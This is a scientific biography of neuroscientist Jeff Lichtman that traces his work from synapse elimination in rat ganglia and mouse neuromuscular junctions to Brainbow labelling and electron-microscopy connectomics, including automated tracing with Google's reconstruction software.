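# Jeff Lichtman: a scientific biography, from nerve–muscle synapses to maps of brain wiring

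## Training and the first discovery: how young nerve cells lose connections

Jeff W. Lichtman (born 1951) is an American neuroscientist at Harvard University who studies how nerve cells connect to one another and how those connections change as an animal grows up. As a graduate student in the 1970s, he found that certain nerve cells in newborn rats each receive signals from about five other cells, but that within weeks most receive signals from only one. The finding led him to ask what decides which connections stay, and whether those connections could be how a brain stores what it has learned. He has worked on these questions ever since. He and his colleagues built methods for seeing the wiring in order to answer them, and those methods made him one of the founders of connectomics, the mapping of every connection in a piece of nervous system.

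A nerve cell, or neuron, has a cell body and usually two kinds of extension. Dendrites are branches that receive signals. The axon is a long fiber that carries the cell's signals away, and it often splits near its end, so one cell can reach many others. Signals pass between cells at synapses, where the axon's ending releases a chemical and the receiving cell responds with a small change in voltage. The supply of a cell by axons is called innervation, which is single when one axon contacts the cell and multiple when several do. One axon can make dozens of synapses on the same cell, so the number of axons reaching a cell and the number of synapses on it are separate quantities, and most of what was surprising in Lichtman's discovery comes from that difference.

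A connectome is a complete map of the connections in a nervous system or a defined part of one. The first, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, covered about 300 nerve cells and took ten years, as Lichtman recalled in an interview with Szalinski (*Pruning Landscapes*, 2014). When he was a student, no such map existed for any part of a mammal, and he had to work out electrically which cells were connected to which, one cell at a time.

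### From Bowdoin to Purves's laboratory

Lichtman graduated from Bowdoin College in Maine in 1973 and received both an MD and a PhD from Washington University in St. Louis in 1980, according to Lichtman Lab's *Jeff W. Lichtman, MD, PhD*. He had no training in neurobiology when he arrived in St. Louis. His undergraduate thesis was in biochemistry, and the earliest paper listed in Lichtman Lab's *1989 and before*, from 1973, is on compounds that block energy production in mitochondria. But he did have early experience with a microscope. His father, a hematologist, had put an old medical-school microscope in the bedroom that Lichtman shared with his brother, and by grade school Lichtman was using it to look at pond life and anything else within reach.

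Dale Purves, who lectured to the first-year medical students, changed Lichtman's direction. Purves had trained as a surgeon before turning to research, and he had only just opened his laboratory. In a 2020 interview, Bitesize Bio's *Jeff W. Lichtman (Harvard University)*, Lichtman attributed his choice of field largely to how compelling Purves was as a teacher. Purves (2020), in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, recalls a nervous second-year student who appeared in 1974 with no project in mind and no good reason for picking him. Purves was inclined to refuse, since the best laboratories he had seen relied on postdoctoral fellows. His department head, Carlton Hunt, pointed out that the MD-PhD students were a highly select group and that this one would cost him nothing, because the National Institutes of Health paid for the program.

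Purves wanted to study nerve cells in mammals but felt he knew too little about the brain to begin there. He had settled on autonomic ganglia, clusters of nerve cells outside the brain that control organs such as the salivary glands. A ganglion is small enough to remove whole and keep alive in a chamber, and an experimenter can record from one of its cells while stimulating the nerves leading into it. The laboratory's early work was largely on how axons from different levels of the spinal cord come to contact the right cells in a ganglion of the neck, and Lichtman began with those experiments.

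### Counting the axons that reach one cell

His own project began almost as an errand. A well-known European scientist had written to Purves that somebody ought to look at the submandibular ganglion, whose cells lie unusually exposed, and Purves passed the suggestion on. The ganglion is a relay on the way to the salivary gland under the jaw. Axons leave the brainstem and end on the ganglion cells, and the ganglion cells send their own, shorter axons into the gland. (Lichtman's mother, on hearing about this, wanted to know whether he had gone to school to study the saliva of rats, as he told Blanding, in *The Brainbow Connection*.)

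Lichtman noticed that each ganglion cell in adult rats seemed to get its input from a single axon. Adult muscle fibers have the same arrangement, and Michael Brown, Jan Jansen and David Van Essen had recently shown that muscle fibers in newborn rats start out with several axons and lose all but one. So Lichtman proposed to check whether nerve cells do this too.

The method relies on two facts about axons. An axon fires completely or not at all, and the axons in a nerve differ in how strong a shock they need before they fire. The experimenter pushes a very fine electrode into one ganglion cell to read its voltage, then shocks the incoming nerve, starting weakly and turning the strength up. When the shock is just strong enough for one of the axons that contact the cell, the cell's voltage jumps by a fixed amount. Turning the shock up further changes nothing until a second axon begins to fire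 as well, and then the response jumps again. The number of jumps is the number of axons. A cell in a newborn rat might behave like this (the values are invented for illustration):

| Shock to the nerve | Response in the cell | Axons firing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 volt | none | 0 |
| 1.2 volts | 3 millivolts | 1 |
| 1.5 volts | 5 millivolts | 2 |
| 1.9 volts | 9 millivolts | 3 |
| 2.4 volts | 11 millivolts | 4 |
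| 3.0 volts | 14 millivolts | 5 |
| 6.0 volts | 14 millivolts | 5 |

The five jumps mean that five axons connect to the cell. The size of each jump gives the strength of that axon's input. The third axon's input is the strongest, at 4 millivolts, and the second and fourth are the weakest, at 2 millivolts each. In a typical adult cell, shocks below a certain strength produce no response, and all stronger shocks produce the same full response.

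The count is a minimum. Two axons that start firing at nearly the same shock strength look like one, and a very weak input can disappear in the electrical noise. Two axons are more likely to be counted as one in a cell with many inputs, so the method is more likely to understate the difference between young and old animals than to create it.

### Fewer axons, more synapses

In newborn rats, Lichtman found an average of about five axons per ganglion cell. The number fell over the first weeks of life, and most, but not all, adult cells had only one. He published this in the *Journal of Physiology* in December 1977. A second paper, in 1980, dealt with the "predominantly single" innervation of these cells. Sheu, Tapia and colleagues described the adult pattern more carefully in *Similar synapse elimination motifs at successive relays in the same efferent pathway*, a much later study from Lichtman's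 laboratory. They wrote that usually only one axon per cell is strong enough to make the cell fire.

Lichtman also counted synapses in the electron microscope and found that their number rose over the same weeks that the number of axons reaching each cell fell from five to one. The remaining axon added synapses faster than the others lost them. In round numbers, a newborn cell with ten synapses might have two from each of five axons, and the same cell a month later might have thirty, all from one. Counting synapses alone would have shown steady growth without revealing that the cell had lost four of its five inputs.

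Synapse elimination also differs from the cell death that Viktor Hamburger, an embryologist at the same university, had described earlier. In work going back to the 1930s, he had shown that many nerve cells die in the embryo, and that the number of survivors depends on how much tissue there is for them to supply. Synapse elimination happens later, and the cells survive. An axon withdraws from some of its targets and strengthens its connections to others.

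Purves told Lichtman to publish the 1977 paper alone because the idea had been Lichtman's. "This was not his agenda. It was my agenda," Lichtman told Bitesize Bio, adding that he could hardly imagine letting one of his own students do the same. *Nature* rejected the manuscript over the Christmas holiday as too specialized, without sending it to reviewers, then ran a news item about the result after he presented it at a meeting. Lichtman recalls Purves mentioning the six or seven papers they already had together, but Lichtman Lab lists five joint papers up to 1980, all published after the solo one.

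Lichtman told The Harvard Crimson (2011) that his doctoral work on the rat salivary ganglion had led him to look for the rules governing which connections stay and which go, and to think of the process as an example of how information about the world alters the nervous system. The 1977 result does not show that experience determines which axon stays connected, and it is hard to say what a rat's salivary ganglion would need to learn. Sheu and colleagues acknowledged forty years later that the purpose of synapse elimination in outgoing pathways like this one remains unclear.

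Their own suggestion had more to do with how nerves supply the gland than with memory. Working in mice, they followed the pathway one step further, to the axons that run from the ganglion cells into the gland, and found a similar pattern. On the first day after birth, the branches of one such axon spread over about 1.8 percent of the gland. At three weeks they covered 0.6 percent, and each small cluster of ducts and secreting cells generally had a single axon to itself. Part of that drop came from the gland's growth, since the area each axon covered was about the same at both ages, although it dipped in between. If the same sorting takes place at two relays in a row, a single axon from the brain can end up controlling one patch of gland, which would be useful whether or not the animal had learned anything.

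### Other ganglia, and Harvard Medical School

The salivary ganglion was a simple case because its cells have few or no dendrites. Lichtman and Purves next studied sympathetic ganglion cells in hamsters, which do have dendrites, and found that these cells also lose surplus axons in early life. Cells with dendrites, however, keep more than one axon. According to Purves, the laboratory's work over those years showed that the more numerous and complex a mature cell's dendrites are, the more axons it keeps. A plausible explanation is that axons ending on separate branches are far enough apart not to displace each other.

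In his 128-page dissertation, *The Development of Synaptic Connections in Autonomic Ganglia* (Lichtman, 1980), Lichtman started from the problem of how nerve cells form the correct number of synapses with the appropriate partners. After completing his two degrees, he became a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard Medical School. VIB Conferences mentions this position without naming the laboratory, which was very probably Eric Frank's. Lichtman and Frank published two papers in 1984 on how axons that carry sensation from the body find the right motor nerve cells in the bullfrog's spinal cord. By the mid-1980s he had returned to Washington University as a faculty member and was working with Purves again.

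### "Principles of Neural Development"

In *Elimination of synapses in the developing nervous system*, published in *Science* in 1980, the two had already used their results to propose that a fall in the number of axons per target cell may be a general feature of neural development, and may be why the nervous system becomes less malleable with age. The first part of this proposal has held up well. *Competition in the development of nerve connections*, a later review of mathematical models, treats early surplus innervation followed by elimination as widespread.

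Sinauer Associates published their 433-page textbook, *Principles of Neural Development*, in 1985 (Bray, 1985, a review with the same title). The book's central idea about the loss of axons is that axons sharing a target cell compete, so that one gains ground as the others lose it.

Three lines of work supported this. Hamburger and Rita Levi-Montalcini had discovered nerve growth factor, a substance that target tissues produce and that certain nerve cells need to survive. Purves had then shown that synapses need upkeep as well. When he cut the axons running from ganglion cells to their targets, the synapses that other cells had made on those ganglion cells weakened within days and most of them vanished, but they came back once the cut axons had regrown. The third line was Lichtman's counts. Together, the three suggested that a target cell supplies its incoming axons with a limited amount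 of some sustaining ("trophic") substance, that axons which obtain more of it keep and extend their synapses, and that the rest withdraw. Electrical activity would influence which axons prevailed. Purves compares the outcome to an ecosystem settling into balance as its members compete for scarce resources, and calls Lichtman the "prime mover" of the work on competition.

The weak point was that nobody had identified the substance axons were competing for on a ganglion cell. Nerve growth factor showed that such a substance could exist, and Purves, who had little interest in molecular work, thought that was enough. Simple competition also doesn't explain why the surviving synapses on cells without dendrites all belong to one axon. If every synapse competed with every other, the endings of a single axon would compete among themselves too, and a mature cell should keep synapses from several axons.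 Synapses from the same axon evidently survive or disappear together, and Purves took this as a sign that electrical activity is involved, since all the endings of an axon are active at the same moment.

Lichtman had only inferred the loss of connections by comparing axon counts from young and older rats, because each recording captured one cell at one age. No one had yet watched an axon lose its connection to a living cell. By the mid-1980s, he and Purves were looking for a dye that would let them look at the same synapse again weeks or months later.

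## The neuromuscular junction at Washington University

Lichtman was on the faculty in St. Louis for about twenty years, from the mid-1980s until he left for Harvard in 2004. By then he was Professor of Neurobiology, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Jeff W. Lichtman*. Biographical notes that credit him with thirty years of research there also count his time as a student in the 1970s. He spent most of his faculty years studying the neuromuscular junction, the synapse where a motor nerve cell's axon meets a muscle fiber. Most of the 29 papers listed in Lichtman Lab's *1990-1999* are about it.

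### Why he chose muscle

Lichtman had found in the salivary ganglion that nerve cells lose some of the axons that contact them, but the loss was hard to watch there because a ganglion cell's synapses are tiny and scattered over its surface. A muscle fiber's synapses all lie in one patch a few hundredths of a millimeter across, often at the surface of the muscle, so anyone who can see that patch can see every axon that contacts the fiber.

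The timing is also convenient for experiments. A week after a mouse is born, about half the junctions in its sternomastoid, a neck muscle just under the skin, have more than one axon, nearly always two. A week later, fewer than one in a thousand do, according to Turney and Lichtman (2012), in *Reversing the Outcome of Synapse Elimination at Developing Neuromuscular Junctions In Vivo*. An experimenter who finds two axons on a fiber at one week can be nearly certain that one will be gone within days.

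The drawback of studying muscle fibers is that they don't store memories. Lichtman was betting that the rules he found in muscle would also apply to nerve cells, and the ganglion results gave him some reason to think they would.

### Looking at the same junction again

Anatomists usually stained nerve endings in dead tissue, which gave them one view per animal. By 1987 Lichtman, Magrassi and Purves had fluorescent dyes that stain nerve endings in a living mouse. To see the muscle's side of the synapse, Lichtman's laboratory used alpha-bungarotoxin, a snake venom protein that sticks to the receptors for acetylcholine, the chemical motor axons release. A large dose paralyzes the muscle, but a brief, dilute dose with a fluorescent tag makes the receptors visible and leaves more than 70 percent of them free, so the muscle keeps working.

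In the 2012 experiments, the researchers anesthetized the mouse, put it on a ventilator, opened the skin of the neck and lifted the muscle slightly on a steel platform under the microscope. Breathing blurs the images, so they turned the ventilator off for 30 to 60 seconds while they took each set. Then they closed the wound, let the mouse wake up, and imaged the same muscle fiber again a day later.

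In a 1987 paper, Lichtman, Magrassi and Purves used this kind of repeated viewing to follow adult junctions for several months. The junctions grew but otherwise changed little. Junctions in some muscles change more. Wigston (1989), in *Remodeling of neuromuscular junctions in adult mouse soleus*, found that 44 percent of junctions in a leg muscle changed shape over six months, though mostly by small additions or deletions, which are very different from the loss of a whole axon.

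To watch axons withdraw from junctions in an adult, Rich and Lichtman (1989), in *In Vivo Visualization of Pre- and Postsynaptic Changes During Synapse Elimination*, crushed the nerve to the muscle and let it grow back. The returning axons settled precisely on the old sites, and for several weeks many junctions had more than one axon, as they do in a newborn. The receptors beneath a contact thinned out before the axon withdrew from it, so Rich and Lichtman could predict which contacts would be lost.

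Rita Balice-Gordon, whom Neurotree's *Jeff W. Lichtman* lists among his postdoctoral researchers in St. Louis, used the method on young mice that were losing axons as part of normal development. In 1993 she and Lichtman reported the same sequence, in which the density of receptors falls in one part of the junction before the nerve ending above that part withdraws. They saw the losing axon withdraw piece by piece, whereas other researchers, relying on earlier and less sensitive recordings, had thought it broke down suddenly, as an injured axon does. Because the receptors belong to the muscle fiber, their early loss also suggested that changes in the fiber help drive the axon out.

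### Joshua Sanes and the fluorescent mice

The dye stained every nerve ending the same color, which made it hard to tell neighboring axons apart. The solution came from Lichtman's work with Joshua Sanes, a colleague at Washington University who studied the molecules that nerve and muscle use to build the junction. They had published together since 1992, and in 1999 they wrote two reviews. One of these, *Development of the vertebrate neuromuscular junction*, is a 54-page account of how the synapse forms, matures and loses its extra axons.

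The other review, *Can molecules explain long-term potentiation?*, was about a lasting increase in a synapse's strength after a burst of intense activity. Many neuroscientists regarded this as the most likely way for a brain to store what it learns. Sanes and Lichtman counted more than a hundred molecules that researchers had linked to potentiation, but doubted that the list explained it. For example, a molecule that a synapse needs to work at all will also seem necessary for strengthening it. The question mattered to Lichtman in particular because potentiation strengthens existing connections, and he suspected that memory might also depend on which connections are kept.

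In 2000 Guoping Feng, Sanes, Lichtman and colleagues described mice whose nerve cells make their own fluorescent label. They attached genes for fluorescent proteins to a stretch of DNA that is active in nerve cells, and the protein fills each labeled axon to its tips. In some strains every motor nerve cell glows. In others only a small, random subset does, so an experimenter can trace one cell's axon through the muscle to all of its endings. Crossing a yellow strain with a cyan one produces mice whose motor nerve cells contain both proteins. In young mice the proportions differ enough from cell to cell to give two axons at the same junction different colors.

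Other laboratories also used the mice. In one study, *Dynamic neuromuscular remodeling precedes motor-unit loss in a mouse model of ALS* (2018), researchers followed single motor nerve cells for up to 76 days in mice with a form of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that kills those cells.

### One axon takes over from another

In *In Vivo Time-Lapse Imaging of Synaptic Takeover*, Walsh and Lichtman (2003) used two colors to track each axon's territory over repeated viewings. Typically one axon gradually withdrew from its sites, and the other grew in to occupy them. In rare cases the second axon left a vacated site empty, and the receptors there soon disappeared. Sometimes an axon that had been losing territory began to gain it, and Walsh and Lichtman couldn't predict which axon would end up with the junction.

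The growing axon might have been pushing the other one off or moving into space that was already empty. Turney and Lichtman saw the second happen at one junction, in a mouse that was ten days old at the first viewing. One axon held the lower part of the junction and a small spot at the top. Twenty-two hours later it had left altogether. Its retreating tip was still visible nearby, and several of the sites it had covered were empty, with their receptors still in place. By 45 hours the remaining axon had grown over those sites.

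Turney and Lichtman made hundreds of attempts to find that one example. At most junctions the two axons partly overlap, and a light microscope can't show whether a site is briefly empty between one axon's withdrawal and the other's takeover. They called withdrawal before takeover only "possibly the general mechanism," and that caution seems about right.

This also conflicts somewhat with the earlier finding that receptors thin out before the axon leaves, since a site without receptors would be of little use to the next axon. Presumably the thinning is often only partial, and electrical recordings that Lichtman's laboratory published in 1997 fit that explanation. The researchers stimulated the two axons on a muscle fiber separately and measured the fiber's response to a single packet of acetylcholine from each. In about 30 percent of 124 fibers with two axons, packets from one axon produced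 unusually small responses, as they would if the receptors beneath it had become sparse but not disappeared. That axon usually also released less acetylcholine.

The same recordings showed that the difference in strength between the two axons grew with age. In the first three days after birth, the stronger axon released on average 2.3 times as many packets as the weaker one, and by days seven to nine the ratio was 3.6. The experimenters estimated that once one axon was four times as strong as the other, the weaker one was gone within about a day.

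### Removing one axon with a laser

These observations suggested competition but could not prove it. Robinson (2012), in *Axons Compete for Neuromuscular Junctions*, lists three explanations: axons might drop branches at random, the properties of the nerve cell and the muscle might determine in advance which branch stays, or the axons might compete. Random loss is hard to reconcile with each muscle fiber ending up with exactly one axon. If each of two axons had an even chance of leaving, regardless of the other, a quarter of all fibers would lose both and another quarter would keep both. A prearranged match between axon and fiber was harder to rule out.

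Turney and Lichtman reasoned that if competition makes the weaker axon withdraw, it should stay when the stronger one is gone. The work continued Lichtman's St. Louis experiments but was published when he was at Harvard. Animal-research committees at both universities approved the protocols. In mice seven or eight days old, they aimed a pulsed infrared laser at one axon for 30 to 60 seconds. The fluorescent protein in the axon absorbed enough light at the focus to damage the axon, while the one next to it showed no visible damage. The damaged branch swelled, broke up and disappeared within about ten hours.

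They succeeded at 15 junctions. At 87 others they damaged an axon but could not complete the experiment, for example because the muscle fiber had rotated or the mouse had died after surgery. At 14 of the 15 they removed the stronger axon, which left the weaker one with an average of 12 percent of the junction. They looked again, usually a day later.

| Share of the junction held by the weaker axon | Number of junctions | Share at the next day's viewing |
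|---|---|---|
| 20 to 50 percent | 3 | 100 percent in two, 75 percent in one |
| 10 percent | 4 | 100 percent in three, 50 percent in one (viewed after 17 hours) |
| 5 percent | 5 | 100 percent in all |
| 1 percent | 2 | 100 percent in both |

None of the 14 weaker axons had withdrawn. Normally the axon with less territory is about twice as likely to withdraw as the other, so it has about a one-in-three chance of staying. At those odds, the chance that all 14 would stay is about one in five million. The change was also quick. The axons that Turney and Lichtman checked at six and twelve hours had lost no more territory, and one was already expanding at 17 hours.

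Even an axon that had already withdrawn from a junction could return. Turney and Lichtman studied 18 junctions that had a single axon and a recently retracted one nearby, and destroyed the axon that remained at the junction. In ten cases the retracted axon turned around and grew back, and axons that had not retracted far were more likely to do so. Withdrawal can therefore be reversed, at least for the first day or two, unlike the program that leads to a cell's death.

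A burned axon is an injury, and injured tissue might release growth signals that play no part in normal development. The junction that lost an axon naturally offers some reassurance, because the delay before takeover there was about the same, but it is only one junction. The laser experiments do show that the muscle fiber doesn't have to fall silent for an axon to grow. In adult mice, Turney and Lichtman removed nerve endings from 5 to 30 percent of a junction, which probably left the fiber working normally, and in 12 of 22 cases neighboring branches of the same axon filled the gap.

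An empty site evidently makes nearby axons grow, but the researchers could not say why. One possibility is that the Schwann cells, which wrap the nerve endings, release a growth factor when they lose contact with an axon. The researchers named GDNF, a protein that strongly stimulates the growth of motor axons, as a candidate. Lichtman's laboratory and its collaborators had already reported in 1998 that muscles that make too much GDNF have too many axons at their junctions. GDNF is at least the sort of substance he and Purves had in mind when they proposed that axons compete for something the target supplies.

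### What decides which axon stays

In principle, one axon can take over a junction without being better than the others at keeping or gaining territory. Turney and Lichtman wrote a simple computer simulation in which six equally capable axons start with randomly scattered sites on one junction. At each step, the program empties a random site and gives it to the axon on a randomly chosen neighboring site, which may be the axon that just lost it. An axon with more sites nearby is therefore more likely to get the empty one. After about a thousand steps, a single axon holds the whole junction. The leading axon changes along the way, and in the published run the winner had started with the least territory. In a model of this kind, an axon's chance of winning is roughly equal to its current share of the sites.

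If chance alone can leave each junction with a single axon, that outcome doesn't show whether activity matters. Finding out requires experiments that change the activity.

Changing the total amount of activity mostly changes how fast synapses are eliminated. *Terminal Schwann cell and vacant site mediated synapse elimination* (2019) reviews experiments in which paralyzing a muscle prolonged elimination and stimulating its nerve sped it up. In young rats, stimulation for several hours a day over a few days cut the share of muscle fibers with multiple axons from about 85 percent to 50 percent.

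Balice-Gordon and Lichtman (1994), in *Long-term synapse loss induced by focal blockade of postsynaptic receptors*, used alpha-bungarotoxin to block the receptors in a small region of a junction. The synapse there disappeared and did not return for a long time. Blocking the entire junction caused no such loss. Blocking receptors therefore leads to synapse loss only if there is activity elsewhere in the same junction.

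This result suggests how activity could make all the endings of one axon survive or disappear together, as Purves had suspected from the ganglion work. If active sites weaken any site that is silent at that moment, endings of the same axon would spare each other, but two axons that fire at different times would weaken each other's endings. In 1992, Lichtman and a colleague had compared such a group of endings to a cartel.

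Nobody knew how an active site would damage a silent one. In *Rapid and reversible effects of activity on acetylcholine receptor density* (1999), Akaaboune, Culican and colleagues found one way that inactivity could harm a site. At working junctions in adult mice, half the receptors are replaced in about 14 days. Two hours after the experimenters blocked transmission, receptors were disappearing 25 times faster, and restoring transmission slowed the loss again. In *Tumor necrosis factor alpha mediates neuromuscular synapse elimination* (2020), Fu, Peng and colleagues reported that an inflammatory signal made by the muscle fiber also plays a part. Injecting it caused nerve endings to separate from the receptors. Deleting its gene in muscle delayed elimination, but deleting it in motor nerve cells or Schwann cells did not.

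The most direct test of relative activity came from the partnership with Sanes. In *Genetic evidence that relative synaptic efficacy biases the outcome of synaptic competition*, Buffelli, Burgess and colleagues (2003) reduced transmission from one of the two axons on a muscle fiber by genetically interfering with the enzyme that makes acetylcholine. The axon with the stronger transmission was much more likely to win. Because both axons were on the same fiber, a difference in the muscle's overall activity could not explain the result.

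Other experiments show that a difference in activity isn't necessary for one axon to displace another. In 2000, researchers in Edinburgh crushed the smaller of two nerves that supply a foot muscle in adult rats, waited for the other nerve's axons to spread over the vacant fibers, and then blocked all signals in the muscle for two weeks. During those weeks the crushed axons grew back and regained all or part of the junction on about 15 percent of the fibers, even though neither set of axons could activate the muscle. This was regrowth after an injury, and normal development may differ. But the simplest way to reconcile the result with the findings of Buffelli and colleagues is that activity influences the competition but isn't required for it.

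Barber and Lichtman argued in 1999 that synapse elimination driven by activity can, paradoxically, leave inactive nerve cells dominant across a whole muscle. A motor nerve cell supplies many fibers, and its success on one may put it at a disadvantage on others.

Bobby Kasthuri and Lichtman found signs of this in a study that Lichtman Lab dates to July 24, 2003, the same day as the one by Buffelli and colleagues. When the same two nerve cells competed for several muscle fibers, the same cell was losing on all of them, and its branches were at nearly the same stage of withdrawal. Cells with more branches tended to lose to cells with fewer. A natural explanation is that each nerve cell has a limited supply of something, perhaps acetylcholine, to divide among its endings. A cell with more endings would have less for each, which would make them weaker and more likely to lose.

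This is harder to reconcile with Walsh and Lichtman's observation that the leading branch could change, unless a nerve cell that loses some of its branches has more resources for the rest and can recover. To check this, Lichtman would have needed to trace every branch of every nerve cell supplying a muscle, but two fluorescent proteins did not provide enough colors to tell them all apart.

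## The move to Harvard and the machinery of brain mapping

In 2004 Lichtman left St. Louis for Harvard, where he joined the Department of Molecular and Cellular Biology and the new Center for Brain Science. Joshua Sanes moved the same year to become the center's first director, and the two kept working together.

At Harvard, Lichtman set out to trace all the axons in a muscle instead of one or two. Lu, Tapia and colleagues argued in *The Interscutularis Muscle Connectome* (2009) that predicting which branches survive requires analyzing the whole group of competing nerve cells. His idea about memory also required complete maps, since a few stained cells show little of the overall pattern of connections.

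Patric Hagmann and Olaf Sporns independently coined the word "connectome" in 2005, according to Vogelstein (2011), in *Q&A*, and both were apparently thinking of magnetic resonance imaging, which shows large bundles of axons. Soon afterward Lichtman and Bobby Kasthuri, his former student in St. Louis, proposed reserving "connectome" for connections between individual nerve cells and calling the coarser maps "projectomes." Blanding credits Lichtman's 2007 paper on Brainbow with the first use of "connectomics," but Hagmann had already used it in the title of his 2005 doctoral thesis.

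### Brainbow

Brainbow extended the fluorescent mice of 2000 from two colors to dozens. Jean Livet, a postdoctoral researcher in Lichtman's laboratory, led the work and published it with Sanes, Lichtman and colleagues in *Nature* in 2007.

The method gives each cell a random color. *Versatile genetic paintbrushes* describes one version, in which the mouse's DNA contains a row of three or four genes for fluorescent proteins. A stop signal follows each gene, so a cell makes only the protein whose gene comes first in the row. Matching pairs of short DNA sequences sit among the genes, and an enzyme called Cre cuts out whatever lies between the two members of a random pair. In a row of red, yellow and cyan, one cut removes red and leaves yellow first, and another removes red and yellow and leaves cyan first. The cut is permanent, so the cell keeps its color.

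One row of three genes can produce only three colors, but the mice carry several copies of the row, and Cre acts on each copy separately. A cell with three copies might end up with two making red and one making cyan. With *n* copies there are (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 possible mixtures, or 10 for three copies and 55 for nine. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, put the number of colors at more than fifty.

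Brainbow worked well in the nerves outside the brain, where axons are fairly thick and sparse. The brain's thinnest axons are only about 100 nanometers across, according to *Automated neuronal reconstruction with super-multicolour Tetbow labelling*, and an ordinary light microscope blurs together anything closer than about 200 nanometers. Several axons can fall within one blurred spot, and their colors merge. The brain also has too many axons for each to have its own color. A piece of mouse cortex that Lichtman's laboratory later mapped, equal in volume to a cube 11 micrometers on a side, contained 1,407 thin axons. If 55 colors were equally common, about 26 of those axons would share each one.

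The original colors were also too dim, according to *Bright multicolor labeling of neuronal circuits with fluorescent proteins and chemical tags* (Sakaguchi, Leiwe and Imai, 2018), which introduced a brighter successor. Lichtman joked to Carroll, in *Jeff Lichtman on the Wiring Diagram of the Brain*, that Brainbow had been "tremendously useful as screensavers." The technique has probably had more influence outside the study of wiring than within it. By making the genes active throughout the body, biologists can follow the descendants of single cells in a developing heart or an intestinal tumor, as *Multicolor strategies for investigating clonal expansion and tissue plasticity* describes.

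### A complete map of one small muscle

The first connectomes Lichtman's laboratory completed in a mammal used a single color, because the available Brainbow mice did not label every motor nerve cell. Lu and colleagues chose the interscutularis, a thin muscle that runs from the base of a mouse's ear to the middle of its skull. They made all its axons glow yellow, took about 150 overlapping stacks of images per muscle, and traced each axon from one image to the next with partly automatic software. A muscle's motor axons and fibers form a closed set, whereas axons enter and leave any block of brain, so a map of the block is always incomplete.

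Lichtman and his colleagues mapped six muscles from four mice. On average, each muscle had 198 fibers supplied by 14.5 axons. Depending on how much it branched, an axon supplied between one and 37 fibers, a range wide enough to explain why some motor nerve cells produce much stronger twitches than others.

The left and right muscles of one mouse had similar numbers of axons and fibers but were wired differently. To compare individual cells across the two sides, Lu and colleagues matched axons by how many fibers each supplied. This assumes that the axons rank in the same order on both sides, and a wrong match would exaggerate the differences. But the layout of the nerve bundles, which doesn't depend on the matching, also differed. Many axons took longer routes than necessary. The researchers suggested that competition between axons early in life produces this variety. That is plausible, but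 an adult muscle shows only the result. Testing the idea would require similar maps of young muscles still losing axons.

### From a block of brain to a set of wires

Lichtman turned to electron microscopes, which resolve far finer detail than light microscopes, to tell apart the axons in a brain. Biologists had used them decades earlier to map the worm's nervous system, cutting and tracing by hand.

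The researchers first soak the tissue in heavy metals such as osmium, which collect in the membranes around cells and deflect electrons, and then harden it in plastic. In 2006 Kenneth Hayworth, Kasthuri, Richard Schalek and Lichtman described an early version of a machine, now called ATUM, that slices the tissue and collects the slices. A diamond knife shaves off a slice, which floats on a small pool of water behind the blade until a moving tape picks it up. In *Saturated Reconstruction of a Volume of Neocortex* (2015), Kasthuri, Hayworth and colleagues used the machine to collect 2,250 slices of mouse brain, each 29 nanometers thick, at about 1,000 a day. They cut the tape into strips and mounted them on silicon wafers, which they could put back under the microscope for a closer look.

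Lichtman told Carroll that the knife wears out after about 3,000 slices and that replacing it risks losing tissue. An axon 100 nanometers thick that runs parallel to the cut occupies only three or four slices, so losing a few slices can make the axon impossible to follow.

Imaging was the next bottleneck. According to Blanding, Lichtman calculated that a conventional electron microscope would need 17 years to image a cubic millimeter of brain tissue. Carl Zeiss built a microscope that scans neighboring patches with 61 electron beams at once, and Lichtman's laboratory got the first one. It cut the time to six months. That is 34 times faster rather than 61, presumably because moving and focusing the sample takes time regardless of the number of beams.

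Tracing takes longer still. Kasthuri and colleagues found that an experienced person needs about 15 minutes to color in every cell fragment in one cubic micrometer. A cubic millimeter contains a billion cubic micrometers, so one person working without a break would need more than 28,000 years.

Viren Jain's group at Google supplied software for the job. The main tool is a flood-filling network, which starts from a point inside a cell and spreads outward until it reaches what it classifies as the cell's boundary. It then starts again elsewhere until it has filled the whole volume. This produces many fragments. To test whether two neighboring fragments belong together, the software fills the area from each one separately and joins them if the results agree.

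Automated reconstruction can wrongly join pieces of different cells or leave one cell in several pieces. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (2024), measured these errors by correcting 104 neurons by hand. In the version of the map they used, an average neuron needed 257 corrections for false joins and 504 for breaks. At that rate, the roughly 16,000 neurons in their sample would need about 12 million corrections. They put an editing tool online and invited other people to help.

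### Whether closeness predicts connection

Before anyone put that much effort into a whole brain, Lichtman's group wanted to know whether an easier method would work. Some modelers of the cortex assumed that axons connect more or less at random with whatever dendrites they pass, an idea known as Peters' rule. If they were right, researchers could use a light microscope to see where axons and dendrites overlap and estimate the connections from that, without looking at each synapse.

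Kasthuri and colleagues tested the assumption in about 1,500 cubic micrometers of mouse cortex, where they had identified all 1,700 synapses. They looked at spines, the small knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses form. In the part they examined most closely, each spine touched about nine excitatory axons but almost always formed a synapse with only one.

They then asked whether axons made multiple synapses on the same dendrite more often than chance would predict. Suppose an axon touches five spines, two of them on dendrite A, and makes synapses on two of the five. If those two were chosen at random, both would be on A one time in ten. The researchers applied this reasoning to 916 axons and 1,036 spines at once, using a computer to reshuffle which of the 7,505 touches were synapses while keeping the number of synapses on every axon and every spine unchanged. In 80,000 reshufflings,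 the typical number of repeat synapses, those an axon made on a dendrite where it already had one, was 52. The real tissue had 78, and no reshuffling reached that number.

They also followed two groups of 63 axons out of the mapped region. Both groups had touched the same dendrite equally often, but only one had made synapses on it. Outside that region, the same group made 11 more synapses on the dendrite, and the other group made one. An axon in this piece of cortex is therefore more likely to form synapses on some dendrites than on others. The experiment can't show whether experience or genes caused this, and it covered a few billionths of one mouse's brain.

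### Worms and a piece of human cortex

In 2021 Daniel Witvliet and colleagues in the laboratories of Mei Zhen, Aravinthan Samuel and Lichtman published connectomes of eight genetically identical worms at ages from hatching to adulthood. *Modeling the Evolution of Biological Neural Networks* summarizes this work. Mapping the eight worms took two years, compared with ten for the first worm, a fortyfold increase in speed by Jain and Lichtman's calculation.

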